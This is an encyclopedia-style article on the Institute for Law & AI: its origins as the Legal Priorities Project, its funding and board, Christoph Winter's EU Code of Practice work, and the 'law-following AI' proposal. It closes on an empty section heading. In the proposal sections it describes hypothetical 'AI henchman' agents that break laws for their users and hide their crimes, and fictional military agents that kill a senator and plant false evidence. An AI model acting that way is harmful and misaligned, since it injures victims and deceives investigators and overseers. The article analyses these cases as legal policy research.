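# The Institute for Law & AI (formerly the Legal Priorities Project) and its leaders

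## How the Legal Priorities Project became the Institute for Law & AI

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a nonprofit think tank that studies the legal problems of artificial intelligence and advises governments, academics and companies on them. Its director is Christoph Winter, a legal scholar at the University of Cambridge. Cullen O'Keefe leads its research, and Mackenzie Arnold leads its work on US policy. LawAI began as the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), which had a much wider scope and tried to work out which legal research would do the most good for future generations.

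Longtermism is the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a key moral priority of our time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Longtermists worry about these risks because such a catastrophe would harm everyone who might have lived afterwards, and many of them count advanced AI among the main sources. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

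### Founding

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came from the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the autumn of 2018. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In its launch announcement, the project named Winter as its leader, who then worked at Harvard and at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The other founding members were O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, Eric Martínez of MIT, and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt. By the time of the announcement, they had raised two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, on the advice of the philanthropic adviser Effective Giving. They had also registered a US nonprofit, hosted a seminar at Harvard Law School and organised a summer research fellowship.

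Accounts of the starting year differ because they count from different events. The idea dates from 2018. LPP later put its "inception" in late 2019, and Winter referred to "early discussions in 2019" in LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). LawAI's About page, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, says that the founders met and launched the project in 2019. The project launched publicly on 30 August 2020, when Schuett posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the forum's wiki entry, *Institute for Law and AI*, gives 2020 as the founding year.

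The About page names Jonas Freund where the 2020 launch announcement named Jonas Schuett. They are almost certainly the same person, although neither page mentions a change of surname. Schuett moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, in 2022 and remained an LPP board member and research affiliate. LawAI's 2025 report lists Freund as a GovAI researcher, a board member and a research affiliate. According to the About page, Winter and Martínez launched the project "with the help of" O'Keefe and Freund, whereas the 2020 announcement listed all four as founders.

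### The research agenda of 2021

The founders wanted to establish "legal priorities research" as a field devoted to working out which problems legal scholars should study, and then studying them. *Legal Priorities Research*, an agenda by Winter, Schuett and eight colleagues, set out the programme in January 2021. It opened with the claim that choosing among causes is important and neglected in legal scholarship.

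In an October 2021 interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, Winter argued that legal scholars should rank the questions they might work on, ideally from first principles and evidence. Winter separated this method from longtermism, the project's own focus. A scholar who cared only about people alive today could use the same method and arrive at a different list. The distinction matters for what came later because an organisation could also change its list without giving up the method.

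The team explained its criteria when a reader of the launch announcement asked why nuclear war was missing. It wanted areas that were "immensely relevant", neglected and tractable, meaning that further work had some prospect of helping. The team replied that nuclear security might be less neglected than the other areas but remained a candidate.

These criteria did not produce a fixed list. At launch LPP had four areas:

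- the governance of advanced AI
- risks from synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms
- extreme risks from climate change
- the design of institutions and their decision-making

Four months later the agenda kept AI, synthetic biology and institutional design, but replaced climate change with meta-research (research about research). It left space governance and animal law for further engagement. AI stayed on the list throughout, while climate change returned in 2022, when Daniel Bertram wrote an additional chapter on its extreme forms.

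### A survey of legal academics

Much of LPP's early work was about whether lawyers would accept the idea of protecting future people. The best example is Martínez and Winter's survey, *Protecting Future Generations*. According to Riley Harris's *Paper summary*, the sample was 516 legal academics from leading universities in the English-speaking and common-law world. Of these, 88.6% were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal.

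Participants scored, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and how much it should. The groups included people alive now, people in the near and far future, animals, the environment and artificial intelligence. Martínez and Winter summarised these answers and those from a companion survey of over 1,000 US adults in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), a post on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog. Both experts and laypeople wanted the law to protect people in the far future roughly two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did. That would be about as much protection as they thought people alive today already had. No other group had so large a gap between perceived and desired protection.

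Of the academics, 74.5% also thought that feasible and predictable legal mechanisms exist for influencing the world at least 100 years from now. At 1,000 years the figure fell to 40.9%, though more still agreed than disagreed. According to Harris, over two-thirds saw some legal basis for giving people living in the next 100 years standing, the right to bring a case in court, in at least some cases. More than half said the same of people living later than that. The participants rated environmental and constitutional law as the most promising fields. When Martínez and Winter asked about particular dangers, 84% thought the law could help with climate change and only 56% with AI, the lowest figure for any cause in the survey.

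Martínez and Winter concluded that legal longtermism, the view that law ought to protect the far future, is common sense and even "a democratic mandate". The survey is good evidence for the narrower claim that a large group of law professors do not find the principle strange. This was an open question in 2021, since longtermists had tended to assume they would first have to win people over. The comparison between groups is also informative, because participants could have given animals or the environment the largest gap and did not.

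But the survey did not force participants to make trade-offs. They scored protection out of 100 and could raise the figure for future people without lowering anyone else's, and they wanted more protection for people alive today as well. A legislature does face trade-offs when it has to pay for flood defences or delay a profitable technology. Martínez and Winter found similar patterns among liberal and conservative academics, but four-fifths of the sample was liberal, so the conservative group was small. The answers also varied with the wording. About 41% agreed in general terms that law could help people a thousand years from now, while 55% thought environmental law in particular could protect the further future. Harris suggests that the abstract question led experts to underestimate the law, but many of them may equally have had no settled view.

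A poll of opinion also cannot establish that the mechanisms work, as a sceptical reader noted in a comment under the Verfassungsblog post. The reader argued that legislators cannot foresee the distant effects of their rules well enough to define a violation, so they end up writing mission statements that courts can hardly apply. The reader added that future people may hold values quite unlike ours. Evidence that Martínez and Winter themselves cite partly supports the first objection. Roughly a third of the constitutions in force refer to future generations, but according to Harris even the strong provisions go unenforced, and no court has allowed future generations to sue.

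### Why the project narrowed

In 2022 LPP was still working on this broad range of issues, with about six full-time posts. It co-organised a conference on longtermism and the law with the University of Hamburg, ran a writing competition on how cost-benefit analysis should treat catastrophic risks, and chose 35 students and graduates from 473 applicants for a week-long summer institute in Oxford. It also did research for a UK bill and a UN declaration on future generations.

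The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) explained its change of course in its 2022 annual report, published in May 2023. Its main reason was that recent breakthroughs had considerably shortened forecasts of when transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, would arrive. LPP wrote that it had always worked on existential risk, but that the shorter timelines were "an update we did not anticipate 2.5 years ago".

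After the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and GPT-4, legal academics and policymakers became more willing to take AI seriously. LPP saw an opportunity in this, and also a danger that officials who understood the power of AI but ignored alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) might lock in bad rules. Meanwhile, researchers on AI risk had begun to agree on useful measures that needed legal work, such as safety evaluations of models and controls on computing power.

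LPP found academics and policymakers less receptive to openly longtermist work after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among the largest donors to effective altruist causes. The collapse also had a financial side, which LPP's list of reasons leaves out. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry, LPP had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm, about as much as it spent in all of 2022. Elsewhere in the report, LPP noted that some large effective altruist funders had scaled back and that it wanted a wider range of donors. It kept some updates for a private version of the report, so it is hard to tell how far money influenced the decision.

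LPP also thought it had largely succeeded in showing that legal protection for future generations was common sense, and it expected diminishing returns from arguing the point further. The survey was part of that case, and LPP listed "law professor surveys" among the work it would now do less of. Its view of its success seems a little generous, because the surveys had found agreement with a principle, and laws that put the principle into practice were still rare. But its judgement that a handful of researchers could add more elsewhere is easier to defend, because one more survey would probably have changed few minds.

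Most of the practical changes follow from the forecast of short timelines. If transformative AI comes soon, LPP reasoned, a laboratory in the United States will probably build it, so US law matters more. The topics it listed included:

- the regulation of computing power
- Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post
- the First Amendment's protection of speech
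- the major questions doctrine, under which US courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency settles a matter of great economic or political weight

Academic journals are slow, so LPP would write more reports and primers for decision-makers. It would prioritize specific legal advice on AI over theory, and AI over other existential risks. It would not start major new projects on general protection for future generations. It also hoped to hire a senior researcher with a background in US law.

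The reasoning is coherent, but it depends heavily on one forecast. If there were several decades to spare, building a community of sympathetic law professors might well have been the better choice. LPP acknowledged that its earlier research had assumed longer timelines.

Along with its new focus, LPP proposed a new way to evaluate laws. Its Most Important Case Hypothesis says that most of a law's effect on society may depend on how it performs in a few extremely important situations, and much less on its average performance. For example, a liability rule might handle thousands of ordinary software failures well but give a developer no reason to prevent the one catastrophic failure. Under the hypothesis, that rule could be bad overall. LPP proposed describing specific disaster scenarios and asking forecasters how a given law would change the probability of each. It conceded that such forecasts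 are difficult and that the hypothesis might not hold. The verdict on a law may also depend on who picks the scenarios.

### The new name

In May 2023 LPP still planned to work on more than AI. It was researching the legal control of biological risks, states' duties under international law to reduce existential risk, and how judges decide cases that involve catastrophic risk. Within about nine months it had renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI.

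The new name of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) probably became public between 28 November 2023 and 16 February 2024. On the first date Matthijs Maas, a senior research fellow, still referred to "LPP's 'AI Foundations Reports'" in the forum post *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance*. The second date was the deadline in a call for summer fellows, in which the organisation introduced itself as LawAI, "formerly the Legal Priorities Project". The title page of *Advanced AI governance* (Maas 2023) has both the new name and the date November 2023, but the institute most likely added the name later, since this is one of the three reports Maas had announced under the old name and its notes still link to LPP's website.

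By the time of that call, LawAI had finished narrowing its focus to AI, and the call did not mention future generations. LawAI wanted law students and postdocs who hoped to spend their careers on the risks of transformative AI. It suggested topics such as liability for harm that AI causes, the existing powers of US agencies, the First Amendment and the EU's AI Act.

LawAI now says that its founders set out to find the most impactful areas for legal research and explored subjects "ranging from pandemic preparedness to institutional design". It says they turned to AI alone because they became convinced that it was the highest-priority legal challenge of the time and saw a lack of rigorous legal research on it. This account is compatible with the 2022 report, and it still reflects the project's old criteria that the stakes are high and too few people are doing the work. But it makes it sound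 as if the founders came to AI only at the end of their search, when AI had been among the project's areas since its launch.

The short version also leaves out longtermism, effective altruism, FTX and the expected diminishing returns. This may be only for brevity, since few organisations revisit old strategy debates on an About page, but the 2022 report suggests another reason. LPP had learned from its conversations with policymakers to make its arguments without "a polarizing effect", and it had seen openly longtermist work become less welcome. LawAI now describes its purpose as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law", which a reader can support without having a view about the far future.

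## Who leads the institute now, and Christoph Winter's work on EU rules

LawAI's spring 2026 advertisement for a chief of staff listed its leadership team as Christoph Winter, Cullen O'Keefe and Mackenzie Arnold. O'Keefe is Managing Director of Research as of November 2026, according to his LawAI profile page. He also heads Legal Frontiers, a team that develops new legal ideas for more advanced AI. Arnold was Managing Director of US Law & Policy in August 2026, according to LawAI's page on him. Some pages from 2026 still list the two men as Director of Research and Director of US Policy, most likely because LawAI changed the titles in the middle of the year.

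LawAI's third research team works on EU law. Emily Gillett was its interim director when the annual report for 2025 came out in May 2026, and LawAI's *Team* page still listed her in that role in June. She is not part of the leadership team. Winter has done much of LawAI's most visible work on EU rules.

O'Keefe graduated from Harvard Law School in 2019 and held legal and policy research roles at OpenAI before joining LawAI's staff. He is also a research affiliate at GovAI. Arnold, another Harvard law graduate, worked on public health law at a New York nonprofit and clerked for Judge Joseph Greenaway of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. The Legal Priorities Project hired Arnold in 2022 as head of strategy and community building, and he was on leave for the clerkship when it published its report on 2022. He researches administrative law, the decisions of government agencies,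 and liability.

In the 2025 report, LawAI also planned to hire three directors during 2026, for automated governance (the use of AI for core tasks of government), programs and talent. None of these posts appeared on the team page in June. This is weak evidence that the searches had failed, because applications for the programs job had closed only on 24 April and candidates still faced a work test, interviews and a paid trial. Applications for the talent job had closed on 6 March, but LawAI was willing to appoint a more junior recruitment manager instead.

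In another advert from the same spring, LawAI sought a director of operations, or a chief operating officer who would run the organisation from day to day so that Winter could concentrate on strategy. The duties included settling who decides what and resolving conflicts between teams. This is ordinary language for such a job, but it also fits an organisation that had more than quadrupled its staff in three years.

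### The board

A US nonprofit has no owners, so its board of directors has final legal responsibility, which includes overseeing the finances and appointing or removing the chief executive. LawAI's corporate name is still Legal Priorities Inc., and its head of operations prepares financial reports for the board. According to *Legal Priorities Inc*, a page by Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, the organisation reported a committee to oversee audits, a policy on keeping records and no loans to its officers. These are basic safeguards, and they are little evidence of how hard the board questions the leadership's strategy.

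The 2022 report lists five board members: Winter, O'Keefe, Eric Martínez, Jade Leung and Jonas Schuett. O'Keefe and Leung both worked at OpenAI at the time. The tax filings in *Legal Priorities Inc*, an entry in ProPublica's database of US nonprofits, show that both left the board in September 2023 but do not include a reason. The 2024 filing lists O'Keefe as a paid director of research.

The 2025 report lists four board members. Winter and Martínez remain, and Martínez now teaches law at the University of Chicago. The other two are Jonas Freund of GovAI, who is almost certainly the former Jonas Schuett, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and joined the board in April 2024. None of the four has a post at an AI company.

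Winter therefore sits on the board that oversees his work as director. Many American nonprofits allow this, and the other three members can set his pay and review his performance without him. But only one of them, Trager, came from outside the founding group, and Martínez has also been paid as treasurer ($15,390 in 2024). The board knows the subject well, but it would be a stronger check on the director if more members had come from outside.

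### Staff and money

LawAI grew from about six full-time posts in 2022 to 20 staff at the start of 2025 and 28 by the end of that year. It expects to grow by half in each of the next two years, which would bring it to about 60 people. Spending has risen faster than staff numbers. The figures up to 2024 come from ProPublica, and the last row is from LawAI's annual report.

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
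|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.16 million | $0.05 million |
| 2021 | $0.75 million | $0.44 million |
| 2022 | $1.46 million | $1.14 million |
| 2023 | $0.96 million | $1.12 million |
| 2024 | $7.85 million | $2.06 million |
| 2025 | not yet published | $5.1 million |

The organisation's finances were tightest in 2023, the year it shifted to AI. It spent $153,000 more than it received, but its net assets fell by about $500,000. A returned grant or an accounting correction might explain the difference. It ended the year with net assets of about $226,000, enough for roughly ten weeks at its rate of spending.

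LawAI's revenue rose eightfold in 2024, and it ended the year with $6 million, which made its 2025 expansion possible. About 71% of the 2025 budget went to staff. Winter's reported pay rose from $75,229 in 2023 to $192,500 in 2024.

In its 2025 report, LawAI thanks foundations and individual donors without naming them, but several funders have published their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and other donors. Open Philanthropy recommends grants for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, to make, and Good Ventures' *Legal Priorities Project* page lists one of these. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc* lists further grants from the funders' tax filings.

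| Funder | Amount | Date or purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | nearly $1.2 million | by July 2022 | EA Forum |
| Effective Altruism Funds | over $130,000 | by July 2022 | EA Forum |
| Jaan Tallinn | $483,000 | three recommended grants, 2021 to 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Open Philanthropy | $170,000 | general support | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy | $75,000 | summer fellowship in law and AI | Open Philanthropy |
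| Open Philanthropy | $34,000 | litigation research, February 2023 | Good Ventures |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $4.97 million | 2024 | Grantable |
| Vanguard Charitable | $245,000 | 2024 | Grantable |
| Future of Life Institute | $15,000 | research on global institutions, 2024 | Grantable |

Most of the early money came from effective altruist funders or donors worried about existential risk. If the whole FTX grant arrived in 2022, it made up about four-fifths of that year's revenue.

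It is hard to tell whether LawAI has since found the wider range of donors it wanted. About two-thirds of its donations in 2024, or $4.97 million, came through the National Philanthropic Trust, which manages donor-advised funds. Donors pay money into these funds and later recommend grants from them, so the tax records name the trust and not the donor. The $4.97 million may have come from one person or several. The trust also passed on $34,000 in 2023, exactly the sum that Open Philanthropy had recommended for litigation research. Good Ventures may therefore have used the trust for that grant, but the match is very weak evidence about who gave the much larger sum a year later.

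LawAI's clearest past tie to an AI company is to OpenAI, through O'Keefe's former job and the two board seats. LawAI also advises companies, but its income from services in 2024 was $151,273, under 2% of revenue, so corporate clients cannot have paid for much of its work that year. LawAI writes that donations help it stay "independent of commercial or political influences". The low service income supports the claim of commercial independence, but outsiders cannot fully check the statement while the largest donors remain unnamed.

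Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends LawAI in *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*. Its main reason is that lawmakers need legal expertise to write AI rules precise enough to survive a challenge in court. It also argues that LawAI could use considerably more money and that people LawAI trained now hold influential posts. The recommendation does not measure how much LawAI's advice has changed any law.

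### Winter and the Code of Practice

Winter is an assistant professor of law and AI at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. His earlier work was more philosophical. He wrote a book on utilitarianism and criminal law, based on his doctorate, and taught a course at ITAM called "Law & Effective Altruism". In 2022 he published a paper with Nick Hollman and David Manheim on how to give an artificial judge the right values. By 2024 he was co-writing articles on questions regulators face, such as how a statute should define a "frontier model".

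The EU faced much the same question. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties only in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out in detail how developers can meet them.

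Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind every developer that offers such a model in the EU. Following the Code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that refuses has to convince the regulator another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the models with systemic risk. It asks a developer first to write a framework that explains how it will judge and control risk. For each model, the developer then has to look for possible dangers, test for them and decide against criteria fixed in advance whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Four dangers always require this treatment:

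- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also protect the model against theft and report its findings to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

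LawAI describes Winter as having "a unique legal advisory role" for the AI Office on the drafting of the chapter. His LawAI profile, *Prof Christoph Winter*, lists him as a former legal advisor to the Code. A short biography from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), *Dr Christoph Winter*, describes his work advising the AI Office in the present tense, but it may be out of date.

These sources do not credit Winter with a particular provision, and nothing published so far shows whether his advice made the chapter stronger or weaker. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. In such a process an adviser's contribution is difficult to trace, even for the people involved. Winter did have access to the drafting while the wording was still open, which few legal scholars had.

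LawAI claims more than this for its EU team, saying its work "contributed significantly to AI regulatory implementation". It can point to Winter's role and to the alumni who have moved to the regulator. Two former research scholars started work at the AI Office in 2025, and two more and a former summer fellow had accepted offers for 2026. These moves may matter more than the advice on the Code, because the Office is short of specialists and its staff will apply the rules for years. LawAI is therefore also helping to train officials whose work it advises on and analyses.

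There has been little time to test the Code. Developers' duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but under the Act the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For the first year, a company that neglected the chapter risked damage to its reputation and a difficult relationship with the AI Office, but not a fine. A good test of the Code will be the first time the Office tells a major developer that its risk assessment is inadequate.

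### Remarks to the European Parliament

In July 2025, the month the Code appeared, Winter spoke before the European Parliament's special committee on the European Democracy Shield. Members of the internal market and civil liberties committees also took part. He had been asked to discuss AI governance and democratic safeguards, and he made two recommendations.

The first was to require AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to follow the law. Winter argued that laws have a democratic legitimacy that a company's own values lack, and that an agent built to follow the law would adjust when a parliament changed it. He warned that without such a requirement, societies risk agents that obey any order. The proposal came from research by O'Keefe, Winter and two colleagues.

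Winter also urged the EU to strengthen the AI Office, which he thought lacked the capacity to build the expertise it would need. He said the Office "operates on less" than the €190 million pay package that Meta had reportedly offered to one AI researcher. The comparison shows why a regulator struggles to hire the people it needs. It is less useful as a guide to how large the budget should be, since a regulator can check a company's safety report without matching the highest offer in the industry.

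The two proposals depend on each other to some extent. A legal duty on AI agents would need an authority able to test whether they comply, and Winter himself said the AI Office was not yet equipped for its existing work. The invitation shows that members of the Parliament wanted to hear Winter's view, but LawAI does not report that they acted on either recommendation.

### The Cambridge Commentary

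In the second half of 2025 the EU team worked mostly on the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, a reference work that explains what the law's provisions mean. LawAI produces it with the University of Cambridge. About a dozen independent contributors write for it, and LawAI staff edit it. The first chapters came out in early 2026, and LawAI planned to publish more that year.

The AI Act has 113 articles, 180 recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose) and 13 annexes. The commentary covers only the rules on general-purpose models and how they are enforced. These are among the least settled parts of the Act, since no earlier law dealt with such models and the courts have had almost no chance to interpret the text. Company lawyers and AI Office officials have to decide what the rules on "systemic risk" require in a particular case, and in European legal systems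 they often consult a commentary when no court has ruled on the question.

If the commentary becomes a standard work, it could affect how people read the law long after the drafting of the Code. LawAI also hopes for an effect outside Europe, because other countries have copied EU rules before, most famously on data protection. These are still ambitions, and citations by courts, regulators or rival scholars would be evidence that the commentary is having an effect.

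Winter's involvement in the Code helps the project because he knows which legal problems came up in the drafting, while a commentator without that experience would have to guess. But his institute is now explaining and assessing rules that its director helped to prepare, and it may be slower than an outsider to conclude that part of the Code requires too little or goes beyond the Act. The independent contributors reduce this risk, provided that LawAI's editors let them criticise the Code freely.

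## Cullen O'Keefe and AI agents that obey the law

The proposal to make AI agents follow the law, which Winter took to the European Parliament, goes back to O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI* (2022), a series of forum posts. O'Keefe was at OpenAI at the time but wrote the posts in a personal capacity. One post warned against relying on vicarious liability, the rule that makes one party, such as an employer, pay for harm that another has caused.

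O'Keefe now develops the idea with the Legal Frontiers team. While LawAI's US and EU teams mostly work on existing laws or bills already under debate, Legal Frontiers works on problems that its members expect more capable AI to cause, and tries to have legal ideas ready before the policy debate starts. In LawAI's 2025 report, O'Keefe writes that the team's proposals should make sense under many forecasts of AI progress, and that most of their impact will come from outside scholars who refine them. Possible future subjects include rules for frontier AI systems built by governments and quick ways to close legal loopholes.

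### The argument

O'Keefe, Winter, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School and Janna Tay of LawAI make the full case for AI agents that obey the law in *Law-Following AI* (2025), published in the Fordham Law Review. They consider agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer, with an expert's skill. They concede that a statute would need a broader definition, since less capable agents could cause many of the same problems.

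O'Keefe and colleagues start from the problem that a perfectly loyal AI agent would also be loyal to a criminal. They call an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user an "AI henchman". It would still avoid many crimes, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, because getting caught would hurt its user. In some ways it would be a better accomplice than a human, because it would have no reason to testify for a lighter sentence, its owner might be able to erase its memory, and it could hide its crimes even from its user, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. They expect some demand for such agents, since every legal constraint makes an agent a little less useful to its owner.

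The usual legal remedy is to punish the user or make them pay afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues want to keep this remedy but doubt it is enough. Victims may never find out that an agent broke the law, or may be unable to prove that it caused their loss. A company may not have the money to pay. The problem is worst in government, where legal immunity protects many officials and the state often pays damages for the rest.

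O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the gap with a hypothetical prison. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. Under present US law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably cover the damages. They conclude that the prisoner would have no remedy if an AI agent ran the prison and forged the same note. The civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person", the state itself is immune, and the medical staff believed the note was real. This conclusion may be too strong, because they do not consider a claim against the company that built the agent or the officials who put it in charge. Such a claim would still be harder to win than one against a human warden.

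O'Keefe and colleagues' solution is to impose legal duties on the AI agent itself. The agent would become a "legal actor", their term for something that the law treats as capable of acting and as having duties. It would not need any rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the opposite way for young children, who have rights but few duties. They compare an agent to a knife that could detect when someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. If such a knife existed, it would be reasonable to require it to retract. They acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model, and they leave open whether some AI systems might deserve legal protection.

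Giving an AI agent legal duties does not free the people behind it from responsibility. The law could also require anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent to ensure it is law-following. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to how the law treats companies. A state grants a corporate charter only for lawful purposes, directors breach their duties if they deliberately make the company break the law, and a court can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law.

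O'Keefe and colleagues mainly want agents to obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and basic tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm. They do not want agents to obey every law, and they care much less about minor offenses such as jaywalking. They would also let an agent take some legal risk, since the law is often uncertain.

The duty would apply first to government. Before an agency could deploy an agent in a sensitive role, such as in the military, the police or a prison, the agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter piece for a general audience, makes the same demand. The Fordham article is much more tentative about private companies. It suggests that developers might have to disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably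 the agents follow them, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a full licensing system could restrict innovation and personal liberty.

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a government would avoid the problem for long by not using AI agents, because agents could improve public services and rival states would adopt them anyway. Officials may also need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones.

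### An unlawful order from a president

In one of the article's fictional cases, set in 2032, President Palmer is losing an election campaign to Senator Stephens. Palmer secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the senator. The agents learn that Stephens will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus, so they hack the bus and steer it over the edge. They also imitate foreign hackers' coding style to mislead investigators.

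If liability is the only safeguard, little would stop Palmer. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. The dissenting justices thought this might cover an order to assassinate a rival. Other lawyers dispute that reading, but a president who found it plausible might take the chance. The threat of prison doesn't deter the agents, and the false trail may protect Palmer from suspicion. Even if the courts convicted Palmer years later, it would be too late to save the senator.

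Human commandos would be much less reliable for such a plot. Soldiers have a duty to disobey such an order and could face a murder charge for carrying it out. Any of them might refuse or tell someone. O'Keefe and colleagues regard the need for many people's cooperation as one of the main protections against tyranny, and loyal AI agents would remove that need.

Law-following agents would assess the order before acting on it. Killing the senator would be murder under military law and an attack on a civilian under the laws of war. The order would therefore be unlawful even if nobody could prosecute the president for giving it, and the agents would refuse. This safeguard would work even if nobody discovered the plot, but it is incomplete. Under the proposal, agents only have to refuse, so Palmer could look for someone else to carry out the killing.

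The case is also legally easy. A more careful president would first obtain a legal opinion that the operation was lawful. Presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, though they usually leave this to the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question whether Congress could require agents to reject such an interpretation. Until someone answers it, law-following design protects well against blatant crimes but much less against abuses that government lawyers have approved.

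### Why the law, and whose reading of it

In the comments under O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), an early critic doubted that the law was the right thing to build into AI. O'Keefe wrote that the proposal covered only a defined set of rules, which was unlikely to be so small as to be worthless. The critic answered that if a law is obviously good in all circumstances, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. The Fordham article suggests the reply that an agent may be following a criminal's preferences.

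Developers could instead give agents ethical values that users cannot override. O'Keefe and colleagues object that this leaves the choice of values to a few companies. They point to Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google had tried to make its images more varied. Laws have the democratic legitimacy that Winter stressed to the Parliament. They are also more practical, because people broadly agree on where to find them and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

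The argument from legitimacy is strong in a working democracy, but it does not apply in a dictatorship, where law-following agents would carry out the ruler's decrees. Even democracies pass unjust laws. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes requires immoral ones. They reply that the law need not be an agent's only constraint and that agents may also reason about ethics. This is reasonable, but someone still has to choose the ethics, which brings back part of the problem. A human official may quietly decline to enforce a cruel but valid law, while a law-following agent would decline only if its developer had also given it other values.

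Vague laws pose the next difficulty. An agent that relied on its own reading of a statute might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore improper ways of influencing the outcome, because expecting to win by bribing the judge or hiding evidence would not make its conduct legal.

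LawAI brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss problems of this kind. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) cover the debates, many of which dealt with weaknesses in the article. O'Keefe, Winter and their 30 co-authors write that participants "generally found the topic intellectually generative and meritorious". The organisers chose the participants, so this is weak evidence of what legal scholars in general think.

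One issue was how an agent should interpret statutes, since some lawyers follow the literal wording and others the purpose. A designer would have to choose an approach, which would then apply automatically in a huge number of cases. In the Fordham article, O'Keefe and colleagues raise the related concern that a single district judge would have extraordinary power if he or she could change how every law-following agent reads a statute. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

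Participants also discussed what happens when nobody can break a rule. People often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support. Jakob Merane, who studies automated enforcement, gave the example of a speed camera that Zurich removed after it had issued millions in fines. Legislators may also have written some rules expecting that officials would rarely apply them. Holli Sargeant warned that agents might discriminate. For example, an agent might learn that men commit more violent crime and then refuse a man a request it would have accepted from a woman.

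O'Keefe and colleagues agree that agents should not obey the law perfectly, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. Someone then has to decide how much legal risk an agent may take. A developer would have a commercial reason to set a high limit, so the regulator would probably have to set it.

### Intent in machines

Many offences depend on what the offender knew or intended. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". If they are right, an AI agent that cheated people would not be committing fraud in the legal sense, because fraud requires intent.

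O'Keefe and colleagues reply that intention may consist largely of a disposition to act towards a goal, which a machine could have without feelings. Courts cannot look inside human minds either, so they infer intent from what people do and say. For an AI agent, they could look at its instructions, its training and the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they act. This written reasoning is useful but unreliable, because it may not show how the model reached its decision.

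Lawmakers could also define offences for AI agents without a mental element, based on the harmful act and whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. This seems the most practical answer, since the aim is to stop agents from doing harm, not to decide how much blame they deserve. Such offences would need careful drafting, because a rule against all false statements in business would treat an honest mistake like a lie.

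Katalina Hernandez Delgado has examined both the legal and technical sides of the proposal. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies an existing counterpart in Spanish law to an actor that has duties without being a legal person. If the comparison holds, the legal category is less new than it sounds, and the harder question is whether developers can build an agent that reliably obeys the law.

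### Whether developers can make agents obey

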